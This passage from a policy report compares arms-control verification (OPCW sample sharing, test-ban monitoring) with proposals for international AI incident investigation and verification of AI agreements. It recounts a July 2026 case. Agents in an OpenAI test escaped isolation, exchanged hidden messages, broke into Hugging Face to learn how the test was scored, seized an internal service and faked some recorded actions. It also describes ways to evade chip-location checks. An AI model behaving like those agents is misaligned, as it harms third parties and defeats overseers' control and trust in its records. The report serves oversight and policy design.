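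The rapid-response teams would resemble the medical teams that the World Health Organization assembles during outbreaks. They would diagnose the threat, advise governments and help limit escalation. Chatham House proposes starting with allies that already share intelligence and basing the teams in the testing network that Britain coordinates. That would save time, but China would probably regard the teams as working for its rivals.

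Chatham House suggests that outsiders monitor AI systems for unusual behaviour through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a company's books. A third state could begin this without permission. But it would miss models that developers use only internally, including the one that led the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How chemical weapons laboratories share samples

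The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends important samples to national laboratories that it has tested and approved. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including four under temporary suspension. Six of the nine middle powers have at least one: Britain, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. Canada, Qatar and the UAE have none. China, Russia and the United States have two each, so the rivals take part in the system they are subject to.

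A laboratory must have an accredited quality system and keep passing tests on samples whose contents the OPCW knows. Its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. One of India's two laboratories recently fell short, scoring C, C and B. Laboratories must report their results within 15 days of opening the test samples, a British government scientist explains in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. If a laboratory fails, the OPCW stops sending it real samples, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

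The best-known case began on 4 March 2018, when somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain said that Russia had used a Soviet-developed nerve agent, Novichok, which Russia denied. As OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) records, Britain asked the organisation for technical help. The investigation then went as follows:

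1. OPCW experts collected samples from the places where two victims had reportedly met the poison, and took medical samples from three people.
2. They sealed the samples and brought them to the OPCW's own laboratory on 23 March.
3. Staff split each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain one part, OPCW records show.
4. The OPCW sent other parts to four designated laboratories, without saying which.
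5. On 12 April it sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to every other member, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018).

The report came 39 days after the poisoning and 20 days after the samples reached the laboratory. It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who had used it. Russia had proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected this on 4 April by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

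Two days after the report, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential results from Spiez. He claimed that the laboratory had found BZ, a different agent that belonged to Western arsenals. Four days later, the OPCW replied that a substance used to make BZ had been in a control sample it had prepared to check that the laboratories were working properly, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*.

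Spiez could not defend itself in the meantime. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact part 2* quotes its spokesman, who said that the contract with the OPCW prevented him from confirming or denying anything. The OPCW had also refused Russia's request to name the laboratories. This secrecy protects scientists from pressure, but it meant that nobody with the facts contradicted Lavrov for four days. An AI facility would need permission to answer such claims within hours.

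A shared facility would also need strong protection. Russian military intelligence officers targeted the OPCW's offices around this time and planned to travel on to a designated laboratory in Switzerland, according to a statement in the UK government's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 89th session*.

The procedure never persuaded Russia, but it gave other governments a reason to accept the British result without having to trust a British laboratory. Persuading other governments is a more realistic aim for an AI facility than persuading the country its findings implicate.

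### How the test-ban network shares data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, in Vienna, monitors continuously for nuclear tests. Its network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and about nine-tenths of them already work. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna. The organization shares the raw data and its own analysis with all member states, and each government decides for itself what happened.

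The network cost about $1 billion to build, and the organisation spends roughly $130 million a year. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries, including the United States, China and India, must all ratify it first. Eight of the nine middle powers have done so, but India has not signed it. Governments have still built and paid for the network since the 1990s, which suggests that monitoring of AI could begin before a binding agreement.

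When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 12 February 2013, member states had a first estimate of its time, place and strength in less than two hours. Vibrations show that something exploded, but proving that the explosion was nuclear requires radioactive material. A station in Japan detected radioactive gases from the test 55 days later. After North Korea's 2009 test, the monitoring network never found any. A shared facility for monitoring AI might likewise detect an unusual pattern in hours but need weeks to explain it.

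Governments can still withhold data. In August 2019, four Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary. But other members expected a steady flow of data, so they could see the gap at once, and it made them suspicious.

In a more recent dispute, an American official accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The Vienna organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which the network can recognise a nuclear test, equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, and the organisation could not establish their cause. The shared data did not settle the dispute but narrowed it to the cause of the events, because both governments had the same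 record of when the ground had moved and by how much.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Training an AI model produces no signal like the tremors from an underground explosion, which reach other countries whether or not the government responsible wants them to. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat even when its work is harmless, so most of the useful evidence is inside the building.

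That evidence is also easy to alter. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint. A developer could send the fingerprints of its logs to a facility in Switzerland every hour without revealing what the logs contain. If investigators later received the logs, they could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed them since, but not whether they were complete or true in the first place.

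Splitting samples between laboratories has a similar limit. If two laboratories each make a mistake once in 20 cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong in only one case in 400. But if somebody has forged the sample, both will give the same wrong answer, however good they are. In Salisbury the OPCW reduced this risk by collecting the samples itself, but in an AI incident the company under suspicion would usually supply the logs.

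Investigators can make as many perfect copies of digital evidence as they need, so American, Chinese and Swiss teams could all examine the same transcript. But copying poses a serious risk to the owner. A soil sample from Salisbury revealed little about British military research, whereas anybody who copies a model's weights has the whole model, and the owner can never be sure of getting every copy back. Developers also treat transcripts as trade secrets, and a government may regard both weights and transcripts as state secrets. Investigators would therefore probably have to work on the developer's premises or in a sealed room that both sides controlled.

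### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would be scored. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated and 700 that joined the attack.

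According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call did not think they needed to stop the test. On 5 July a second alarm led them to find that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests two days later. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

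Hugging Face, an American company, found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose; they turned out to be American. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

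On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later another alarm went off at OpenAI. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and other credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

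OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings and invited METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR published its findings on 26 August, 44 days after the break-in ended, which is about as long as the chemical weapons investigators took in the Salisbury case.

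OpenAI decided which dates METR would cover and could remove anything not already public from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect their own data from OpenAI's systems. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems.

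The evidence also had weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded actions, although the fakes METR found were only small, obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message records on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit them. METR thinks the agents probably did not edit them, but it could not rule this out. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

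METR also admits it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but a body that can investigate only by invitation will always have this worry.

OpenAI never published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and METR describes them only in general terms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR also could not explain why so many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, wanted Congress to find out what had happened between the end of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery of it (Tech Policy Press, *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). OpenAI's report later covered part of that period, but METR did not check it.

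Arnold and Llerena, two critics quoted by Common Dreams, object that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a US agency that can demand documents and testimony, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after plane crashes. METR itself has proposed that companies record all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

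### What a shared facility would have added

A shared facility could have linked the two companies sooner. Each had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing credentials, a server name and an account name. If Hugging Face had sent fingerprints of these to the facility on 16 July, it could have asked every major developer to search for a match. This might have saved up to four days. The break-in was already over, but agents were still active inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

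If OpenAI had deposited fingerprints of its logs with the facility every hour, investigators could also have determined whether agents changed old entries on 19 July. The facility could have used models unrelated to those under investigation to read the transcripts, and paid for its own computing. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. A government could afford that, so money would not be the main obstacle to independence.

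The facility's greatest weakness would have been its lack of legal power. OpenAI could have refused it access, or the US government could have told OpenAI to refuse. A middle power could compel a company to hand over records only where it had jurisdiction, as the UAE might over servers in Abu Dhabi.

The July case was also unusually easy to attribute. Both companies were American, and OpenAI admitted responsibility, which people tend to believe when the admission is embarrassing. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese platform and OpenAI had denied it, the Chinese company could have produced a server name, but the US government might have said that someone had planted it. A third state that had received fingerprints of both companies' records before the accusation could have checked whether the records matched.

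Ebner and colleagues think countries could start reporting incidents to one another fairly soon, because this would not require sharing sensitive details or computing power.

### How to detect a broken agreement

Monitoring a promise not to train a dangerous model is a different task, and the draft treaties to halt or limit AI development depend on it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check on each other. They think verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but most methods need years of research first. The last column of the table adds what a third state could offer.

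| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | What a third state could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Ready, if inspectors get access | Inspectors |
| Chips report their location | Smuggled chips | Needs chips that resist tampering | Servers that time the replies |
| Inspectors re-run samples of declared work | A hidden training run | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | The data centre |
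| Operators limit the data links between groups of chips | Links that could join the groups for training | Minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors |
| A secure processor checks each chip's work | Work that differs from the declaration | One version needs under two years to design and test | A laboratory to test the device |
| Both sides test a model inside secure hardware | A model that differs from the declared one | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not safe from governments | A test site |
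| Inspectors interview staff and protect whistleblowers | Secret projects | Ready | Legal protection and residence |

A chip's response time can show roughly where it is because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Someone could defeat the method by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting it in a device close to the server.

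Inspectors can check a data centre's register of everything its chips have done by re-running a random sample of the entries and comparing the results. If the operator has falsified 1% of the entries, a sample of 300 gives the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The inspectors need the operator's code and data, so both governments must trust the place where the re-running is done. The method also does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

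Limits on data links rely on the fact that chips training a model together have to exchange huge updates, while a model in use as a chatbot sends out only text. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, a group of chips could send about 250,000 words or parts of words per second, but a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 23 days. Researchers keep finding ways to compress these updates, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time.

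*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways that monitoring AI chips could fail. Smuggled chips may leave no records. Governments may hide chips in military data centres or refuse to let rivals inspect those sites. If a government suspects that somebody has defeated the monitoring, it may insist that its rival switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Switching them off would also end their ordinary commercial use.

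Barnett considers it close to impossible to prove that a government or company has deleted a dangerous model. Developers may need 10,000 or more chips to train such a model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a government said in a crisis that it had destroyed the model responsible, inspectors could confirm that certain servers no longer ran it, but they could not rule out copies elsewhere.

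Among the nine middle powers, Switzerland and Singapore look like the best hosts for a data centre that both the United States and China trust. Each has a laboratory in the chemical weapons network and works with both governments. Switzerland also has Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden access in its chips, and Americans would have similar doubts about Huawei's. The host would probably need to use both kinds of chip and let American and Chinese engineers inspect each other's.
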